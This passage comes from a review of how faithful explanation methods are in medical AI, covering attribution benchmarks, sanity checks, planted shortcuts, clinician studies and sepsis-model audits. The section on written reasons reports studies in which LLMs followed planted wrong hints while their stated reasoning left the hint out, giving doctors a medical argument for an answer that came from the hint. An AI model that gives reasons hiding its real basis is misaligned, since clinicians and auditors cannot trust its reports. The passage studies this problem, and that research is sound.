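If a map predicts a drop of 0.20 and the output drops by 0.05, the squared error is 0.0225. Low values of this measure, called infidelity, are good. However, Guo and colleagues use the same term for a correlation between −1 and 1, where high values are good.

Sensitivity measures robustness, as the largest change in the map when the image changes by no more than a small amount $r$:

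$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le r}\bigl\lVert\phi(x+e)-\phi(x)\bigr\rVert$$

A low value is usually good, but a method that drew the same picture for every patient would get a perfect zero.

Deletion and insertion have the same weakness as LIME and KernelSHAP, since they need the model's output for inputs unlike any in its training data. A network's confidence may fall because the software has removed evidence of disease, or because the radiograph is now full of grey squares. Guo and colleagues point out that faithfulness metrics often conflict, and they train a separate network to produce explanations that do well on ten metrics at once. After training, this network no longer needs access to the clinical model, which would be convenient for a hospital. But if the vendor updated the model, the explanations would still describe the old version.

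### Medical images

Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on three networks, using one set of everyday photographs and ten small medical datasets. The medical images include CT slices, retinal scans, microscope slides, skin photographs and breast ultrasounds. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. CLIP was pretrained to match images with captions.

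Ten of the methods need internal access. The exception is occlusion, which covered one 10-by-10-pixel square at a time and so needed about 480 queries per image. SmoothGrad, one of the ten, averages the gradients over 25 noisy copies of the image to reduce speckle. The study ranked the methods on six metrics and averaged the ranks. These are the overall positions of five of them:

| Method | Access | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
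|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradients | Gradients | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Occlusion | Queries | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |

The published rankings skip some positions and run up to 12 on the two transformers. No method is ranked second or third on ViT-Base, so occlusion's rank of 5 is the third-best result. Occlusion, the only model-agnostic method, was therefore among the best three on every network, while SmoothGrad was first on one and near the bottom on another. The overall rankings include everyday photographs, but occlusion does no worse without them. In a simple average over the five groups of medical images, it ranks third, second and first on the three networks.

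Kowsar and colleagues suggest that gradients are less useful on CLIP because it was originally trained to match images with text rather than to separate diagnoses. Occlusion would avoid this problem by measuring the output directly. They also suggest that SmoothGrad's averaging over noise helps with the rough gradients of a convolutional network but blurs the more coherent gradients of a transformer. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

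Results also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 4.4 for retinal scans but 7.8 for CT, which is worse than the 6 expected from a method chosen at random. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM had the best average rank for CT.

The differences between methods are often small. On ResNet-50, the simple averages for medical images range from 4.7 for the best method to 6.9 for the worst, a fairly narrow spread around 6. The tables are also inconsistent in places. For everyday photographs on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank is 2.67 in one table and 4.50 in another.

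Two of the six metrics have identical values in every ResNet-50 result, so the average rank includes the same numbers twice. Both metrics start with a blurred image and restore the regions that the map ranks highest. One measures the network's confidence, and the other measures whether the classification is correct. On two of the ten medical datasets, ResNet-50 assigned practically every image to the same class, and Kowsar and colleagues note that both metrics fail on those datasets.

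Infidelity scores barely differed between methods. On ResNet-50 with everyday photographs, they ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090, while sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.77. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the methods differ mainly in robustness, but the infidelity scores may be similar because every map was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before scoring. Rescaling discards the sign and size of the attributions, which infidelity is meant to test.

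The metrics can conflict badly, as they did on breast ultrasound images. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score of the 11 methods (0.41) and the worst insertion score (0.47). The other ten scored between 0.72 and 0.92 on deletion and between 0.77 and 0.88 on insertion. The network therefore usually stayed confident with much of the image missing, whichever pixels the software removed first. Scores like these may reflect how the network treats damaged images more than how well the maps explain its predictions.

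There is little sign that the deletion test unfairly favors occlusion, although both cover up pixels. On ViT-Base with everyday photographs, occlusion had the worst deletion score of all 11 methods.

The benchmark also differs from hospital practice. It enlarged small images to 224 by 224 pixels, which adds no detail, and it left out both chest radiograph datasets because the networks' predictions on them were too poor or unstable. It scored maps only for images the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't show how the methods behave when the network is wrong, which a hospital investigating a missed tumour would need to know.

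### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

Earlier studies of medical heat maps mostly tested them differently, by comparing the highlighted area with a radiologist's outline. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Nishanth Arun and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on chest radiographs. All eight located collapsed lungs and pneumonia less accurately than networks trained specifically to locate them. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Adriel Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven but was worse than the radiologists, especially for small or irregularly shaped findings.

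Overlap measures plausibility, because the outline shows where the disease is, not what the network used. If a network detected pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the film, a faithful map would highlight the marker and score zero. A map that highlighted anything cloudy, regardless of what the network used, could score close to 1 and hide the fault that an auditor most needs to find.

Even when the network is sound, a low overlap score may mean that the map is unfaithful or that the network relies on a different area from the one the radiologist outlined. To recognise a collapsed lung, for example, a network may need only the thin line at the lung's edge, whereas the radiologist outlines the whole air-filled space. If the line takes up a tenth of that space, a perfectly faithful map has an overlap of 0.1.

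If a vendor says that its heat map shows a radiologist where to look, overlap with an outline is the right test, and the results of these studies are a good reason to doubt the claim. They can't show whether the map misrepresents the network or the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Deleting the highlighted pixels and running the network again would help to distinguish these two errors.

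### Highlighted words

Language models that read clinical notes or answer medical questions can be explained in more ways than image classifiers can. With query access, an auditor can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Many models also write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. Researchers with internal access can read the attention weights or train a probe, a small classifier, to predict an attribute such as a patient's race from the model's activations. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

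In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested attention in three models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They used two deletion-based measures. Sufficiency is the drop in performance when the model sees only the highlighted words, which should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, which should be large.

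The newest of the three models, PLM-ICD, did well on the first test. With only the 200 tokens (words or parts of words) that got the most attention, or 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. It did less well on the second test, where removing the highlighted words lowered its performance less than that of an older model, LAAT, apparently because PLM-ICD could use evidence for the same codes elsewhere in the text. Discharge summaries often mention a diagnosis several times. As with the two overlapping kidney measurements earlier, deleting one piece of evidence may leave the prediction unchanged even though the model used it.

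Li and colleagues also had medical professionals mark the evidence for each code in 150 summaries. They scored highlights against this evidence with F1, which is high only if the highlights include most of the marked words and few others. The attention highlights scored between 6.5% and 8.8%. Gemini 2 Flash, a general language model prompted to find evidence for the same codes, scored 37.3%. Length probably accounts for some of the gap, since the attention highlights contained 200 tokens and the professionals marked about 13 per code.

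A hospital's coding staff would no doubt prefer Gemini's highlights, which are evidence that a code is right. The highlights do not explain why the coding model chose that code, because Gemini did not assign it. The study tested faithfulness only for attention.

Developers can also train a model's highlights to look better. When Li and colleagues trained PLM-ICD's attention to resemble Gemini's highlights, its overlap with the human annotations rose by about one percentage point, while the model's coding performance stayed almost the same. An auditor who judged the model by its highlights would have rated it slightly higher after this training.

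### Written reasons

An auditor can obtain a model's written reasons without access to its internals. These reasons are further output from the model rather than the product of an explanation method, so the auditor has to test them like any other output.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each step in a model's written reasoning, they blanked out the corresponding part of the question and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

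The other 90% of the steps may still have been relevant. An exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so the model may reach the same answer when any one of them is removed. The study also reports that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and takes this as a sign that the reasons were often unfaithful. But the first rate comes from only the 8 questions ChatGPT answered incorrectly, and the second from the 92 it answered correctly. Its overall accuracy fell slightly when steps were missing.

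The study's other main test is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the suggested option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. A doctor reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's reasons would have seen a medical argument for an answer that had come from the hint.

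Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, made clinical edits to questions from four medical benchmarks and tested 14 models. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of cases across the 11 models whose reasoning was visible, the written reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer did not change. The researchers call this percentage the chain-decoupling rate.

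Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a fault. The evidence of unfaithfulness therefore depends on the reasoning not mentioning the edit. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because some edits changed the patient's age or sex, which good reasoning about a drug may not need to mention. The rate is also a poor guide to quality, since it was lowest, at 26%, for Meditron-7B, which answered only 24% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

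Two other results in the study support its conclusion better. When Xu and colleagues corrupted the written reasoning and had the models continue from it, accuracy hardly changed, and it did not fall when they asked the models to answer without written reasoning. The models could have worked out the answer again from the intact question, but then the written reasoning did not produce it. Most of these models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The reasoning text of the three commercial models in the study was not available, so the researchers could test only their answers.

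How researchers change the question affects what they can conclude. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to write realistic alternatives, such as a patient with a different mental status on arrival. For one exam question, mental status had a relatively large effect on the answers of both models tested, but their explanations often left it out. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) deletes the words instead and checks whether the answer changes. Deletion is simpler and needs no second model, but it can leave a question that no doctor would write. Rewriting the question avoids that problem, but how realistic the alternatives are depends on the second model.

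### Three explanations of the same bias

Ahsan and Wallace (2025) come closest to a direct comparison for clinical text in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They looked for racial bias in two open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using a sparse autoencoder, the models' written explanations and changes to the input.

The researchers first examined the models' internals by training a probe to predict from the autoencoder's features whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the discharge summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to the words "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. On its own, this feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

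To test whether the feature affected the output, they increased its activation while each model judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. A similar increase in a feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model's reason for its new answer referred to the patient's stress and anxiety.

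They then described the patient in the same clinical text as either Black or white and compared each model's log-odds of answering "yes". All five comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The largest was 0.51, for the risk of uterine fibroids. A difference of that size would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% for a white patient to 62% for a Black patient with the same history. For pain relief, the two models were biased in opposite directions.

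Switching off the autoencoder's race features had almost no effect on these differences in three of the five comparisons and reduced them only slightly in the other two, which suggests that the autoencoder had not found their cause. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five comparisons but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race may be spread across many features and mixed up with clinical concepts.

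The 80-point jump therefore overstates how much the feature matters in ordinary use, because forcing a feature to a high value can put the network into a state that no real note would produce. A similar problem arises when a model scores a patient who could not exist.

Even so, the autoencoder found the link with cocaine and incarceration, which the changes to the input could have missed. Swapping "African-American" for "white" tests only the model's response to an explicit statement of race, and few of the discharge summaries contained one. The link suggests that the model may also infer race from other words, which an auditor could then test with queries. Without access to the model's internals, the auditor would have had to guess which words to try.

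The labels on internal features need checking too. The existing public description of one feature was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries the feature responded to heart valve replacements.

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) applies six attribution methods to language models for Alzheimer's disease, with and without a sparse autoencoder. It compares the results on 50 patients per class, scoring how concentrated and stable the highlights are. Concentrated, stable highlights are easier to read but can still be unfaithful to the model.

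### What decides the comparison

Whether model-specific or model-agnostic methods are more faithful depends on the model, the data and the metric. Ebraheem and colleagues' claim about efficiency is well supported, since occlusion takes far more computation than Grad-CAM, but their claim about fidelity does not hold in general. Occlusion did better than most gradient methods in the image benchmark, and simply changing the wording revealed a bias in Gemma that switching off its race features could not explain.

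In most of these comparisons, the methods also differ in more than their level of access to the model. LIME and TreeSHAP calculate different quantities, as do occlusion and Grad-CAM. A cleaner experiment would run KernelSHAP and the version of TreeSHAP that uses reference patients on the same forest with the same references, so that only KernelSHAP's sampling error could make their results differ.

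A hospital can test a vendor's explanation maps itself instead of relying on a published ranking. Deletion and insertion need only a finished map and query access to the model, even if the vendor used gradients to make the map. The hospital could cover the regions that the vendor's software highlights on a sample of its own scans and record how far the model's score falls. It should also cover random regions of the same size, because the score may fall when any part of a scan is missing.

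## Experiments with a known fault

In most of the comparisons in the previous section, nobody knew the right explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a network to have a known fault. For example, they can train it on hand radiographs in which only the youngest patients' images carry a hospital tag. If they confirm that the network uses the tag, then an explanation that leaves out the tag is wrong.

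This design suits auditing because it measures how often a method misses a real fault and how often it indicates one in a sound model. It also complements the impossibility theorem, which covers only the worst case. The main drawback is that planted faults are usually cruder than accidental ones, so a method that finds a planted tag may still miss a subtler fault.

### Randomising the network

The simplest faulty network is one that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and drew a new saliency map after each step. A map that stays the same throughout cannot explain what the network learned in training.

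"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a test in which a new network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. That network could not have learned a real relation between images and labels, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method gave the same maps when the diagnoses for a set of CT scans had been assigned at random, it would explain nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

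Adebayo and colleagues used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures crisper. It failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. Guided Backprop maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained model. On a scan, a doctor would also expect highlights along the outline of an organ or tumour, so a map like this could be plausible while containing almost no information about the network.

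Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the positive and negative attributions were scrambled almost immediately. This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 5 and 5, and the baseline is black:

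| | Average gradients | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0, 1.5, 2 |
| Random network | −0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0, −1, 0.5 |

A heat map that shows only the size of each attribution highlights the same two pixels in both cases. On a hand radiograph with a black background, the hand would therefore stand out whatever the network had learned. An auditor should ask for maps that show positive and negative values in different colours.

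### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit. The trained and random networks would then have similar maps, and both maps could be correct.

To avoid this, they designed tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. They added shapes to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both highlighted the right object for each network, and the random network's maps looked different. The same happened with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. So Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned, at least when the picture contains a competing object.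 Many medical images show one organ in the middle and little else, which is closer to the situation in which Guided Backprop failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how researchers score the test. A common score is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps:

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{c+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}\times\frac{k+2\bar A\,\bar B}{k+\bar A^2+\bar B^2}$$

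Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the means of the two patches, var and cov are variance and covariance, and $c$ and $k$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they score close to 0. This counts as an excellent result because a low score means the map changed. Gradient maps are noisy, and the score cannot distinguish this noise from a real response to the new weights.

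Binder and colleagues add that some maps should stay similar after randomisation. If only the top layers are randomised, the lower ones still work as before. When those lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the patch blank both before and after. In a network whose connections skip layers, they found that even the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. They also measured faithfulness by covering parts of the image with a blurred copy. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backprop had done worse than both under randomisation.

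These are good reasons not to rank methods by their randomisation scores. Some doubt remains about Guided Backprop, however, because its maps stayed the same in the 2018 experiments even after all the trained weights had been randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results can also depend on how the new weights are drawn. Auditors who write that a method "passed the sanity checks" should therefore specify the network, images and procedure.

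### The same test on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, an early version of the overlap study described in the previous section, randomised networks that detect collapsed lungs and pneumonia. For each method, they set a pass mark equal to the average similarity between maps of different patients. A method passed if the trained and fully random networks' maps of the same patient were less alike than that. Some of their results reversed those of 2018:

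| Method | Everyday images, 2018 | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The pass mark may explain part of the reversal. Noisy gradient maps of two patients have little in common, so the mark is low and hard to get under. Chest radiographs all have roughly the same outline, so a method that draws outlines gets a higher mark, which is easier to get under. Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that passed every time. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, also found it the most sensitive to random weights and labels.

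XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions, had the best overlap with the radiologists' markings on both datasets and failed the randomisation test on both. Its overlap score for pneumonia was 0.519. Arun and colleagues also scored a map that ignored both the patient and the network, made by averaging all the boxes radiologists had drawn in the training and validation data. This map scored 0.465, higher than each of the other seven methods, so a map can get a high overlap score without explaining the network.

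Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way. A hospital usually can't run the test itself because that requires changing the vendor's weights, but it could ask the vendor for the results. The test is less useful for occlusion, which scores each region only by how the output changes, so its maps can't be independent of the network as Guided Backprop's were.

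### Shortcuts that the auditor suspects

A network that relies on a shortcut is more dangerous than a random network because it can look accurate, whereas checking a random network's accuracy would show that it is useless. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts in radiographs of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand images, which the network had to sort by age group, they linked one group to a visible hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background.

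They first checked that each network really used its shortcut. For a shortcut linked to class $j$, such as children before puberty, the score was

$$P\bigl(\text{prediction with the cue}=j\;\big|\;\text{prediction without the cue}\neq j\bigr)$$

If pasting the tag onto 100 radiographs of older patients makes the network classify 90 of them as pre-pubertal, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

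They then compared each map with the correct one, which highlights only the tag. For the hand radiographs, the average similarity on SSIM was:

| Method | Network that uses the tag | Sound network, same tag in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

As the first column shows, every method highlighted the tag when the network used it, but the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag would have little basis for concluding that the model relied on it.

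No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A heat map shows where a network is responding, but blur is a property of a region rather than an object in it. A highlighted background could mean that the network responds to the blur, to the background's brightness or to something else there.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which needs access to the network's internals and examples of a concept the user chooses. It finds the direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it also missed the blur.

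An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut does not need any of these methods. Adebayo and colleagues established the right answer with a check that needs only query access. The auditor adds the cue to the images, runs the model again and counts how many predictions change. This works for blur as well as for tags. Testing 100 images takes 200 queries, and the result directly measures the cue's effect on the prediction.

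### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Direct testing doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know which cue to add. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and sound networks' maps on images without a planted cue. The more alike the maps are, the less likely an auditor is to notice a problem. For the hospital-tag fault, the similarity on hand radiographs was 0.75 for Guided Backprop but 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods.

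Any two networks can have different maps, so the lower figures do not establish that the maps contain a warning. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on the same chest radiographs, without planting anything, and the similarity between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps was only 0.18 for collapsed lungs and 0.27 for pneumonia. An auditor would also not normally have a sound version of the vendor's model for comparison. If some of the auditor's images included the tag, a map might draw attention to it, but because of the false alarms in the table above, the auditor would still have to test the tag by querying the model.

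*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticises these similarity measures as hard to interpret and impossible to compare across kinds of explanation. It uses a measure based on information theory and finds that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a planted cue, but in a form that people usually can't see. Software could use this information by looking for patterns across many maps, but it is little help to a radiologist looking at one.

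Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They used the dog task and asked how likely participants were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median ratings for the model that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
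| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. People who saw the most influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their lower rating did not show that they had found the fault.

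All of the methods in this study need internal access. The best-known experiment of this kind with a query-based method comes from the original LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs where only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. That is a much better result than SmoothGrad's, but snow fills a large part of a photograph, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether LIME would find a hospital tag more reliably than SmoothGrad. Running LIME, occlusion and Grad-CAM on the same faulty radiograph networks would show whether internal access helps to find the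 fault, and would take little work now that the networks are easy to make.

All of these experiments also assume an honest developer. Researchers have shown that a dishonest one could build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on, whether the explanation method only queries the model or reads its internals.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Even when an explanation reveals a fault, someone has to notice it, and hospitals often expect clinicians to do so. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this expectation in a randomised trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest radiographs and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure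 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy, which was 73.0% without AI:

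| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased models | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points without heat maps and 9 with them. The estimated effect of the heat maps was a gain of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with either a modest benefit or a small harm. Heat maps also improved accuracy by 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that clinicians used them specifically to catch the bias. According to MDedge, most of the loss without heat maps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have.

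University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations were therefore not misleading, and a perfectly faithful one would probably not have helped much more, because the evidence of the fault was already on the screen.

The trial was an online survey, so clinicians might behave differently with real patients and colleagues to consult. The participants were also younger than average, and most were not specialists in reading radiographs. Each saw only three biased predictions, and one odd heat map could be a quirk. An auditor who reviewed the predictions for 200 patients over 80 would have a good chance of seeing the pattern. A hospital should therefore look for systematic bias in its stored predictions and not rely on clinicians with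 heat maps to catch it.

### Accuracy, reliance and trust

Explanations could still help clinicians decide how much weight to give an ordinary prediction from a sound model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied this with nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. The participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The model was a version of ProtoPNet, so each explanation matched parts of the scan to parts of training images.

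The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 with the model's estimates and 14.3 with explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and individual results varied widely. With explanations, six of the ten participants did better, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6. Participants who said the explanations had helped them had generally improved, but nothing known about the participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would improve. One participant wrote that the highlighted boxes often bore no relation to the test image.

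Nicolson and colleagues measured trust and reliance separately. Trust is what a clinician says about the model, and reliance is how far the clinician's estimate moves towards the model's. Neither changed significantly when explanations were added, although average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. Clinicians' confidence in their own estimates did rise, but only from 3.33 to 3.39.

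Of the study's measures, appropriate reliance is the closest to fault detection. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately if they moved towards its estimate when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, and did not when it was less accurate. They did so for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also saw the explanations last, after practising twice, and sonographers normally measure the fetal head instead of judging age by eye. However, the model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better simply to accept its estimates.

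*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), from an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator, reports a more positive result. In a pilot study, explanations of individual predictions increased both clinicians' trust and their diagnostic accuracy. Higher trust is an improvement only if clinicians can still withhold it when the model is wrong, and the group remained concerned about over-reliance on the AI's suggestions.

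### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians often want explanations they cannot use. Researchers developing a tool to detect cachexia, a dangerous wasting syndrome, in patients with lung cancer interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany. Seven called an explanation essential and four said it would be nice to have. The researchers then showed them a SHAP explanation for an invented patient. Most were unfamiliar with its features. Only a minority said they could use the features in a meaningful way, and all of them were specialists in nuclear medicine, not the doctors who treat these patients. More accurate Shapley values would not have solved this problem.

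*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation for a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and doctors saw attributions from Integrated Gradients, rules from Anchors, and counterfactuals (changes that would lower the predicted risk). On a scale from −2 to 2, they agreed most that attributions increased their trust in the predictions (0.54), followed by counterfactuals (0.37) and rules (0.30). They also rated attributions easiest to understand. Nearly half wanted to see more than one type together, and about three-quarters preferred a short list of important features to a full one.

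The paper calls all three types model-agnostic, but Integrated Gradients needs the network's gradients, so a hospital with only query access could not produce the attributions that clinicians liked best. It could use KernelSHAP to make a similar-looking list, which clinicians might like just as much, but the attribution values could differ.

The explanations also influenced how clinicians thought about the patients. After each one, clinicians could revise their list of the five features that best indicated high risk, and they made the most changes after seeing attributions. That could be useful if the model detected something the clinician missed, but a faulty model could mislead them in the same way. The study could not distinguish these possibilities because all five patients were invented cases that the model rated as high risk, and an expert had checked that they looked high risk to a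 clinician too. A clinician who would trust any model with an explanation could therefore have given the same answers as one who could spot a faulty model.

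## Audits of real clinical systems

Auditors of a real clinical system do not know whether it has a fault or which fault to look for, unlike the researchers in the previous section's experiments, who had planted the faults themselves. In the best-known audits of clinical AI, auditors' access ranged from a table of stored scores to a full copy of the model. Those with the least access found faults in the most widely used products.

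### Stored scores and outcomes

The best-known audit of the Epic Sepsis Model needed only stored scores and patient records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, compared the first version's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the vendor's figures. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) adds that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that it flagged almost a fifth of all stays.

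The researchers traced much of the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, without using an explanation method. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise and not what matters to patients. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Both sides may have measured accuracy correctly, but for different outcomes. Attributions might have shown how often antibiotic orders drove the alerts, but not that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, because the definition of the outcome is not one of the model's inputs.

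A sepsis model's results at one hospital were a poor guide to its results at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations of the model's first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

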